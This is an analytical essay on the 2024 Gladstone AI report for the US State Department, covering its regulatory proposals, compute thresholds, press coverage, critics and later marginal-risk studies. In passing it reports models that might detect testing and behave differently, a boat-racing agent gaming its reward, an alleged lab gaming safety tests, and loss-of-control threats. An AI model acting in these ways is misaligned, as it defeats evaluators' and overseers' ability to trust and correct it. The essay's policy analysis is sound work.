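The authors grouped their proposals into five "lines of effort", in which temporary controls would allow time to set up permanent ones. In the first, covering one to three years, the executive branch would create an AI Observatory to follow the technology, set up a task force to oversee interim safety rules for developers, and tighten controls on the supply chain. Time reports that the government could, for example, make export licenses for advanced chips depend on built-in technology that shows whether someone is using them for a large training run. The authors named four laws that might already allow the president to impose interim rules, including the Defense Production Act, but cautioned that they might not apply.

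The second line of effort is preparation inside government. Officials would receive training, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and agree on a list of warning signs. The House of Lords committee had just complained that Britain lacked such a list. The third is research. The government would fund AI safety research, including work on aligning AGI with human intentions, and develop standards for the industry. The authors warned that existing tests could not cover everything a model might do, and that a sufficiently capable model might recognize when it was being tested and behave differently.

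The fourth line of effort includes the most far-reaching domestic proposals, which would require action by Congress. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and issue licenses. Developers would need its permission to train and release models above a certain size, and training models above a higher limit would be illegal. Congress would also establish civil and criminal liability for harm from AI. According to Time, the report says the authorities should urgently consider whether to ban the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. It also suggests that the regulator could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but concedes that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

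The regulator would have emergency powers for fast-moving incidents that could cause irreversible harm. Mowshowitz writes that officials could suspend a company's license, order it to stop particular activities or take precautions, and, in the extreme case, impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their economic losses if the action turned out to be unjustified.

In the fifth line of effort, the United States would persuade other countries to write the same safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply of advanced chips and other essential components. The authors hoped for an eventual treaty backed by reports from cloud companies and by tracking built into the hardware. They presented the plan as adjustable, saying that existing offices could take on some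 of the new tasks and that specialists should check recommendations that might be flawed.

### Breakout timelines and compute tiers

To decide how strict the rules should be, the authors used an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train an AI system from scratch that matches the best existing one. The term resembles "breakout time" in nuclear policy, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A longer timeline gives a government more time to notice an attempt and respond, so the authors wanted regulators to choose a target timeline based on how much warning their contingency planners needed.

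In its simplest form, the calculation divides the work by the speed at which someone can do it. If *F* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train the model and *R* is the number an actor can perform each second, the timeline is

*T* = *F* / *R*.

The report's example regime was designed so that, under worst-case assumptions, an unlicensed group would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The full calculation was more detailed, but round numbers show the principle. Suppose that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that a leading chip of the time performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A group with 1,100 such chips would need about 18 months. With 11,000 chips it would need less than two months, so a regulator who wanted to guarantee 18 months would have to limit unlicensed groups to about 1,100 chips each. If better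 algorithms halved the number of operations, 1,100 chips would be enough to train the model in nine months, and the regulator would have to halve the limit to restore the 18 months. Worst-case assumptions about algorithms and access to chips therefore lead to low limits.

In the example, the report sorted models into tiers by the computation used to train them. According to Mowshowitz, Tier 2 begins at 10^23 FLOP, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A reply from the report's side later described these numbers as illustrations, not recommendations. Developers of Tier 2 models would also have to run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a score of 70% would move a model into Tier 3. The report described a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights as an irreversible event that could create a significant risk to national security. It judged Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for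 now because people might lose control of them.

The example rules would have prohibited companies from training a model similar to GPT-4 from scratch, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.1 times the start of Tier 4. GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would have fallen in Tier 3.

Time described the example differently, saying the ban would start just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. That description does not fit a limit of 10^25 if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. If the estimate is a little more than twice the true figure, however, GPT-4 would fall into a lower tier.

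Governments have used similar numbers for milder rules. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 to identify models subject to controls, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used that figure to decide which developers must report to the government. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been banned under the example in *Defense in Depth*, while its developer would have faced extra requirements in Europe and no duty to report under the American order.

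### From the text to the headlines

Harris and colleagues begin the executive summary by describing risks that resemble weapons of mass destruction or could help people make them. Near the end, they compare the potential effect of AGI on global security to the introduction of nuclear weapons. The word "extinction" appears only in a footnote and in the title of a news article in the bibliography. The footnote defines catastrophic risks as those of events "up to and including" ones that would lead to human extinction. Harris and colleagues thus used one term for the entire range of harms that the House of Lords committee had divided into catastrophic and existential.

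The phrase that attracted attention comes from the full report, which says that advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". Time obtained the report before its publication on 11 March 2024 and put "extinction-level" in its headline. The article's first sentence kept the qualification "in the worst case", but the headline omitted it. A shorter title on the same page, "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says", stated the possibility as fact.

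CNN's headline also used "extinction-level" but kept "could". Egan began the story with "catastrophic" national security risks and mentioned extinction two paragraphs later. He then cited forecasts from other sources, including an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google, of a 10% chance of human extinction within three decades. A hurried reader could easily attribute Hinton's estimate to the State Department's contractor.

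The headline of *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), in the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, said that AI was creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the opening of the State Department report's executive summary, but the summary used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction-like", and omitting "like" makes the claim stronger.

Time and CNN both said that the report did not represent the government's views. A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned it. A White House spokesperson called Biden's executive order the most significant action any government had taken on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

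The authors continued to campaign for their proposals. Beall had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that launched the day the report came out. It aimed to get Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. In June Gladstone AI turned the plan into a policy guide for members of Congress, with proposals on licensing, liability and whistleblowers.

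## The objections to the State Department's report and the replies

Several people who reacted to the State Department's report in March 2024 had not read all 284 pages. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the proposals as detailed and concrete, though its writer had read only the executive summary and skimmed the rest. William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI company Lightning AI, was responding to Time's coverage of the report. According to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, he called it a "very silly claim" that open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event, and said closed AI was more likely to cause one. Harris and colleagues had not made that claim about open-source AI in particular, and they wanted to license closed labs too.

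### Extinction and the fear of falling behind

In Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*, Joel Meyer, who led the creation of the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, called the warning of human extinction "quite alarmist" and opposed "onerous restrictions" on frontier AI. He said other countries were developing AI too, so holding American companies back would only put the United States at a disadvantage. He also wanted AI's scientific and medical benefits.

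Meyer neither estimated the probability of extinction nor argued that it was low. When the interviewer asked how AI could destroy humanity, he named the two dangers in the report: AI-powered weapons in the wrong hands and people losing control of advanced systems. The interviewer had introduced the report as warning of a "clear danger" of extinction, which is stronger than the report's own wording, and Meyer may have been rejecting that stronger claim. He seems to have disagreed with the report less about the danger than about how to respond to it.

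His point about other countries is a reason to lower *e*, the decision rule's term for the share of the harm that a measure would prevent. If an American ban on large training runs moved them to China, it would prevent very little. The Harris brothers replied that the United States had no secure lead to lose. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis". Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes security at frontier labs as far below what they would need to resist attacks by hostile states.

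It is hard to check how much model theft has occurred. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz noted that there were no reports of stolen model weights turning up elsewhere. The Harrises had heard of a lab security official who found this reassuring, and they thought him naïve because a state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to reveal it. Even if they are right, theft is a reason for stricter security but doesn't justify a ban on training, since a company can secure its weights and still build a larger model.

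Mowshowitz, who supported the general plan, conceded part of Meyer's case. He thought restrictions at the report's example limits would gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He expected little harm if the limits were much higher.

### Hype with a good plan

In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg interviewed David Bader, director of the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Bader saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats. He thought AGI was a long way off because current models were biased and often made things up, and said "we do have some time to think about it". He still considered the report's five lines of effort good ways forward, and particularly liked securing the supply chain. He wanted officials to also remember bias, deepfakes and disinformation,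 and doubted that any government could fully control AI.

Someone can doubt that AGI is near and still support much of the plan. Trained officials, agreed warning signs and better security at the labs are fairly cheap, and they would help against people who misuse much weaker systems. But the case for the proposed ban on the largest training runs depends heavily on the danger of losing control, and if Bader is right about the time available, Congress could wait for better evidence before passing it. Bader did not distinguish between the proposals, so his general approval is little evidence that he supports the ban, the most disputed of them.

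Some people expect AI progress to stall. The report's reply, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, was that the labs and their engineers expected otherwise, and that a well-targeted rule would have little effect if no major advances came. A limit set above every existing model would restrict almost nothing if nobody could build a better one. This is a good argument for a high limit, but not for the report's example limits, which would have covered models that companies were already selling.

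### The evidence behind the warning

Mowshowitz wrote the most damaging review of the report's evidence, though he mostly agreed with its conclusions. He thought the report was useful for readers new to the subject, who might take the danger more seriously because a government had paid for the work, but he called it "a failure" as an attempt to convince an informed skeptic.

One of his complaints was that the authors argued from authority. They answered LeCun's and Ng's doubts only by citing other researchers who disagreed with them, which doesn't help a reader who has no way to choose between the experts.

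The executive summary has the same weakness. It cites 14 sources. Two are parts of an earlier survey by Harris and colleagues, and one is an academic paper arguing that optimal policies tend to seek power. The other eleven are statements by people at AI companies or news stories about those companies and their leaders. Its opening sentence, about risks resembling weapons of mass destruction, cites the survey, the academic paper, a 2022 tweet, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive.

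Statements by developers have some value as evidence because developers see models before the public does. But Krietzberg found a passage in the full report where the authors admit that AI companies "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities". Informed skeptics would also have known most of these statements already, and hearing them again gives them no reason to change their minds.

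Krietzberg complained that the authors claimed to have evidence that advanced AI might seek power but did not explore it. They had set out much of their case four months earlier in another document for the State Department. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) describes six forms of weaponization, including mass cyberattacks and biological weapons, and several ways in which an AI system's goals might diverge from its developers' intentions. One example is an OpenAI system that played a boat-racing game and learned to circle around collecting points instead of finishing the race. This shows that a system can satisfy its literal goal while defeating the purpose. Whether a far more capable system could escape human control is a separate question, and the authors said in the later report that reasoning from today's weaker systems had "significant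 limitations".

The survey's evidence on weapons is more concrete but also open to dispute. Harris and colleagues wrote that AI could already help untrained users re-engineer biochemical compounds. The month before, British officials had judged that current models added little to the biological danger. Both statements can be true if the same users could have done the same with a search engine. Harris and colleagues also made a testable forecast that by about November 2026 AI systems would "very likely" show at least some of a list of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out catastrophic malware attacks or assisting in the design of biological weapons.

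### Three people out of two hundred

Mowshowitz also objected to how the authors used their interviews. They had spoken to about 200 people but reported the opinions of only three to show that frontier labs were unprepared for a loss of control. A skeptic could assume that these three were the most worried and that the rest felt fine.

Such quotations hardly help a reader decide whether alarm about the labs was rare or common among the interviewees. Suppose that each of 200 interviewees had only a 4% chance of being alarmed. There would still be about a 99% chance of finding at least three alarmed people to quote. If each had a 50% chance, finding three would be practically certain, so the quotations are almost equally likely in both cases.

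Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had looked for every important group with an informed opinion, including skeptics, and that government specialists in weapons of mass destruction had tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. Edouard Harris wrote on X that the team had gone in "looking for reasons to change our minds".

This reasonably answers the suspicion that the authors spoke only to people who agreed with them, but the proportions remain unknown. The government specialists were also better placed to judge the claims about weapons than the claims about systems nobody had yet built.

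A survey could have solved the problem by putting the same questions to a random sample of technical staff at each lab, promising anonymity, and publishing all the answers along with the number of people who refused. Mowshowitz suggested asking what percentage thought their own lab was unprepared. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would have been about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a small worried minority from a majority. The labs might not have supplied staff lists, but even a count of opinions among the existing interviewees would have been more informative than three quotations.

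Some of the interview material doesn't depend on the number of witnesses. If one reliable person saw a lab test a new autonomous agent without any monitoring, that is enough to establish that it happened. The authors had several such accounts. In Time's companion article, an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab accused it of gaming its safety tests. The Harrises told The Washington Times about researchers who worked on AI on their laptops at Starbucks. Google DeepMind responded that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. Outsiders could not investigate because the authors withheld the names of both labs and witnesses.

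### The estimates of 4% to 20%

The same problems affect the report's most alarming numbers, the estimates of a 4% to 20% chance of an irreversible AI incident in 2024, which the authors collected in December 2023. According to Krietzberg, Edouard Harris later said that they had asked only "5-10" people. Harris described the 20% figure as somewhat anomalous, but said that people working on the most advanced systems always gave higher numbers.

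Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the report but endorsed a post that VentureBeat took to be about the poll's unscientific method. A commenter on the post said a Twitter poll would be more representative.

The small number of respondents is less of a problem than it looks. If the authors had chosen five researchers at random, there would have been about a 94% chance that the median opinion of all such researchers lay between the lowest and highest of the five answers. (The range misses the median only if all five answers fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.) But they asked the people they could reach instead, and researchers who are willing to be interviewed for a report on catastrophe may be more worried than their colleagues.

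The question was also unclear. In the report, it concerned an incident with "global and irreversible effects". Edouard Harris worded it differently in a summary on X, which *On the Gladstone Report* quotes: "What's the chance we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Someone who thought that companies might make a fatal mistake in 2024, with consequences arriving years later, could give a low answer to the report's version and a high answer to the one on X.

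Mowshowitz pointed out that the question set no minimum size for the harm, so even an AI effort that swung a presidential election could count. If "catastrophic" meant at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, his own answer would have been near the lower end of the range. He thought the same figures would be "crazy high" as estimates of the chance of human extinction in a single year. At a constant 20% a year, the chance of extinction within a decade would be 89%, and even at 4% it would be 34%.

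No AI catastrophe occurred in 2024, but this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, since even the most worried one saw an 80% chance that the year would pass safely. Under the wording from X, nobody can yet say whether the world took a path to catastrophe that year. The answers show that a few people inside the labs were seriously worried, but they don't provide a usable value of *p* for the decision rule.

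### The dispute over the example thresholds

Mowshowitz liked the idea of sorting models by the computing power used to train them but thought the report's thresholds were far too low. Banning models above 10^25 FLOP, as in the report's example, would mean either withdrawing existing models or granting their owners a permanent monopoly, and he thought the evidence did not come close to justifying either. He also doubted that leaking the weights of GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model, would be a "big deal".

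The lowest limit he considered sane and realistic for an outright ban was 10^27 FLOP, almost 48 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Ben Brooks, who had led public policy at the AI company Stability AI, also criticized the report and focused mostly on these numbers.

One of the report's authors replied that both men had mistaken examples for recommendations. The author said the numbers only showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of limits, and that any specific limit might be out of date within months. The executive summary supports this reply. In it, Harris and colleagues refer to an "example regulatory regime" and expect regulators to set their own thresholds.

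Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought the warning should have appeared wherever a reader might come across the numbers alone. He said people would treat an example as a proposal, so authors should choose one they would be willing to adopt.

The authors are right that they did not propose a ban on GPT-4. But the example shows that, under their method, a regulator could allow larger models only by accepting less than 18 months of warning or dropping the worst-case assumptions. Critics can therefore fairly object to the margin of safety the authors recommended, whatever the status of the numbers.

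One argument for setting a low limit on computing power from the start is that better algorithms will let developers build more capable systems within any fixed limit, and legislators may find it hard to tighten a rule once an industry has grown up under it. On the other hand, a strict limit would give developers a strong reason to find more efficient methods. According to Time, the report's authors admitted that such progress could eventually make it impractical to control AI by limiting computing power.

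Cohere objected to using training computation as the measure of risk, arguing in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024) that more computation does not necessarily mean more risk. The objection applies equally to the thresholds in European and American rules, but mistakes would do more harm under the ban in the report's example. A ban that covered a harmless model would keep everyone from using it, whereas a reporting rule would require its developer to fill in some forms.

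### Whether Washington would adopt it

Time described the proposed ban to Greg Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it. American policy used computing thresholds to trigger extra transparency and other requirements, and he expected this to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He sympathized with the worry about open-weight models but asked whether a ban on publishing them would simply move their developers to Europe.

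The Harrises told Time that they expected many in the industry to find their recommendations overzealous. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said they had spent a long time looking for an alternative to restricting it.

Mowshowitz guessed that a year or two earlier Allen would have called mandatory reporting thresholds very unlikely too, and the government had since introduced them. He expected further shocks to change opinion again.

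Later events partly support both men. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, bipartisan legislation in the summer of 2026 raised the possibility that the US government could intervene to shut down dangerous AI systems. This power is close to the emergency powers in the Gladstone plan, part of a set of recommendations that Time had called "previously unthinkable", but it is much narrower than a standing ban on training large systems.

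Restrictions on open-weight models remained unpopular. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, also from 2026, reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter defending these models. Some members of the Trump administration disliked open-weight models because the best ones came from China, but had not explicitly asked for a full ban.

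The State Department never publicly adopted the plan. It did not answer when Time asked whether its nonproliferation bureau had decided to add AI to its list of risks. In June 2024 it told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and that experts disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risk. That month Gladstone AI asked Congress to hold open hearings on licensing and liability.

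A measure prevents no harm unless a government adopts it, so political prospects matter in judging the plan, though they have no bearing on whether the warning was true. If officials have limited time, they may do more good by pursuing the proposals for training and security, which face less resistance.

### The authors' business and the critics' employers

Gladstone stood to gain from its own advice. Time noted that the company ran AI briefings for government employees, and that parts of its plan called for heavy spending on educating officials about AI. Gladstone says it is a for-profit company that earns most of its revenue from government and sells training, consulting and AI products for national security. Mark Beall's political fundraising group was another reason for suspicion, because it launched the same day as the report.

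Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, had no ties to organizations with an interest in the result, and had no say in the timing of Beall's launch. This is a good answer to the common accusation that technology billionaires fund those who warn of extinction. Krietzberg quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru making that complaint in general terms, but it doesn't fit a company without donors. However, Harris's answer doesn't address Gladstone's commercial interest, since a firm that sells AI training to officials benefits when they decide they need more of it.

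Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, looked for bias in the authors' earlier opinions. According to VentureBeat, she pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question". In this thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Harris's interest in it doesn't make his later findings false, but it does make it harder to accept his statement on X that the team began with "no preconceptions", especially since he and his brother had left their previous company to work on these risks.

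Several critics had commercial interests in AI. When Meyer spoke to Nextgov, he ran the public-sector business of Domino Data Lab, a software company, and he urged agencies to adopt AI faster and buy from American startups. Gomez's company develops large language models, so licensing and computing limits could affect it directly. Falcon sells a platform for open-source AI development. A Stability AI submission to the government included an annex on the economic benefits of open models and named Brooks as the contact.

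Brooks kept his opinion after he left that job. In an August 2025 article, written while he was a fellow at Harvard, he argues that frontier AI should be open source (AI Frontiers, *Ben Brooks*). An employer's interest may explain why someone speaks up without determining what they believe, and the same could be true of the Harrises.

Readers can judge many of the claims on both sides without settling these questions of motive. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind the example thresholds or check whether GPT-4 exceeds them. But only the authors know what their anonymous sources told them and which statements they left out, so the company's interest in the findings matters most for the interviews.

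## The demand for evidence of added risk, 2024 to 2026

The claim that a report is alarmist is hard to test because people disagree about how much alarm the danger deserves. In 2024 several critics raised a narrower complaint that evidence could confirm or refute. They asked whether those who warned of misuse had shown any *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI model adds beyond what existing tools allow. If a criminal could find the same information with a search engine, the danger may be real, but restricting AI will do little to reduce it.

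*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out a procedure for assessing added risk. It is dated 27 February 2024, the day after Harris and colleagues gave their report to the State Department. The paper concerns open-weight models, whose publication Harris and colleagues thought the authorities might need to ban. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but three worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models.

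### Six steps and a phishing email

The procedure has six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyze threats. One threat Kapoor and colleagues considered was spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends an email that looks personal to trick someone into handing over money or a password. They applied the steps to a 2023 paper in which the researcher Hazell warned that language models could help scammers do this on a large scale.

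An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly, describing low-skilled attackers who plan the scam themselves and leave the writing to a model. The second step is to establish how much harm already occurs without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much they harm society. The third step is to examine existing defenses, such as email providers' filters. Kapoor and colleagues found little in the paper about how well these work.

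In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk. For phishing, this would mean showing that open models help scammers get past the defenses, which Hazell had not examined. In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt. Hazell discussed defenses that use AI, but not whether anyone would need them. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether the filters will fail and whether scammers could already write convincing emails cheaply.

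A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose scammers send a million emails, filters let 1% through, and one in 1,000 recipients loses $500. Ten people then lose $5,000 in total. If an AI model makes the emails convincing enough to fool twice as many recipients, the loss rises to $10,000 and the marginal risk is $5,000. If email providers then improve their filters so that only 0.5% get through, the loss falls back to $5,000 and the marginal risk disappears.

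The marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. If the scammers could have gotten equally good emails from a closed model such as ChatGPT, AI has still added $5,000 of risk, but publishing a model's weights has added none. A critic and a defender of open-weight models can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the marginal risk, because the critic compares the model with a world without AI and the defender compares it with a world that already has ChatGPT.

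In the decision rule, marginal risk sets the maximum value of *e*, the share of expected harm that a measure would prevent. If half the harm would happen without the model, even a perfectly enforced ban can prevent only the other half.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily wrong, but that it did not by itself show that open models had made society less safe.

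Their own analyses did not always favor open models. They considered the marginal risk low when hackers use AI to search for flaws in software, because defenders can use the same tools. They found the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and users can easily remove its safeguards. They also saw few promising defenses against such images.

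The procedure has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged. It does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also excluded AI takeover, which they mentioned in a footnote as a speculative scenario, so their test does not address loss of control. Much of the case for the State Department report's proposed ban depended on that risk. Nearly all of it would be marginal, because existing tools such as search engines cannot resist being shut down, but it is difficult to estimate its probability at all.

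Comparing each new model only with the one before it can also hide a series of small increases. If each release adds 10% to the risk, no single one looks alarming, but ten of them multiply the risk by 2.6.

### An official report that declined to recommend restrictions

The US government applied the marginal-risk test later that year. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024 and got 332 replies. In July it published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

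The officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater when a model's weights were open than when they were closed. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases, since no policy can recall weights that people have already downloaded. They added that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another.

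The officials concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. They thought this could change if developers trained models on sensitive data or greatly improved the models' multi-step reasoning. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and expertise.

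They were less sure about cyberattacks. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI might continue that trend without greatly changing it. They thought the main near-term risk added by open models might be phishing and similar deception. In an endnote, they mentioned loss of control as an "as-yet speculative" risk that would probably require abilities that current systems lacked.

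NTIA compared three policies. Restricting the publication of model weights might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states, but it could also slow safety research, drive investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Promoting openness, or leaving developers alone, would burden them least but make it harder for the government to anticipate new dangers. NTIA recommended the third policy, monitoring the risks and preparing to act.

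NTIA reasoned that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would limit what evidence could be gathered, because outside researchers learn about these models by examining them.

For this monitoring, the government would standardize audits of AI models, require them where appropriate, and pay for research on risks. It would watch the best closed models especially closely, because open models tend to reach similar abilities months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". A shorter runway gives officials less time to respond before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

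For each danger, officials would also choose indicators, thresholds and possible responses in advance. NTIA illustrated this with a grid for weapons, which plots how much training a person would need to make a weapon with AI's help against how hard it is to buy the materials. If a person with a specialized master's degree could do it with materials that anyone may legally buy, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials, but it might do nothing if the materials were already heavily regulated. The House of Lords committee and Harris and colleagues had wanted agreed warning signs of this kind.

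NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in its plan. The government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Evidence that would justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had released the dangerous models, when it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

The report's scope was another problem, because the executive order defined the relevant models as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed an older model with 70 billion on several tests. People were also making fake sexual images with models well below the limit, so the definition mostly excluded the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk.

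NTIA's press release was more positive about open models than its findings were. It said that the agency was "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring (NTIA, 2024). Someone who read only the first part might conclude that NTIA had found open models safe, when it had found that it could not tell. Time's headline about the State Department report had similarly left out a qualification, but that omission made AI seem more dangerous.

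In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order. The next month Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the revocation might permanently stall a proposed Commerce Department rule requiring developers to report on their models and computing power. The case for monitoring AI instead of restricting it is much weaker if the government does not monitor it.

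### Experiments with and without AI

An uplift study measures marginal risk more directly, by comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a safer substitute for one, with and without AI. Two early studies concerned biological weapons: a 2024 RAND Corporation study of attack planning by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, and an OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet.

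These results are now mainly of historical interest. They came from early models, and the participants planned or looked things up but did no laboratory work. A person who finds good instructions may still be unable to follow them, and a later model may give much better help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the experiment into a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, which normally screen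 for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be with the internet alone, or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

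The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial did not detect a difference, which is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but poor evidence against a moderate one.

Other results hint at a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the clearest case, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74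 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect. They added this analysis after seeing how low completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen beforehand.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

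The trial gives some support to those who think that warnings about AI and biological weapons go further than the evidence supports. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, but the main result showed no increase. They also overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI. In 2023 Harris and colleagues claimed that AI could already help untrained people re-engineer biochemical compounds. The trial suggests that any such help was still modest two years later.

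But the trial tested only one kind of attacker. Hong and colleagues think people with training may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological threats, helped fund the trial. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

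A modest effect can matter if the possible loss is large. Suppose that the annual chance of an attack causing $1,000 billion in damage is 0.1% without AI. If AI makes the attack 1.42 times as likely, it adds 0.042 percentage points to the chance and $0.42 billion a year to the expected loss. At the top of the interval, AI would add $1.62 billion a year, while at the bottom it would make the attack less likely. An uplift study provides the ratio, but the original 0.1% requires a separate estimate. If AI also leads more people to attempt an attack, the ratio for each attempt will understate the total effect.

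The results were also soon out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. A government that waits for a laboratory trial of every model will usually read about models that companies have already replaced. The International AI Safety Report calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma".

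### How much evidence a government should wait for

The demand for evidence soon entered debates about legislation. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and said regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risks. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues collected all these statements.

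Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. They also rejected the precautionary principle, which calls for protecting against a grave danger before it is proven. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They preferred making society more resilient to trying to keep powerful models in a few hands.

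If they are right, the decision rule has no usable *p*, and nobody can show that an expensive measure is worth its cost. The informal estimates in the State Department report illustrate their point well. But doing nothing is also a choice, and a government can defend it only by assuming that the expected harm is small.

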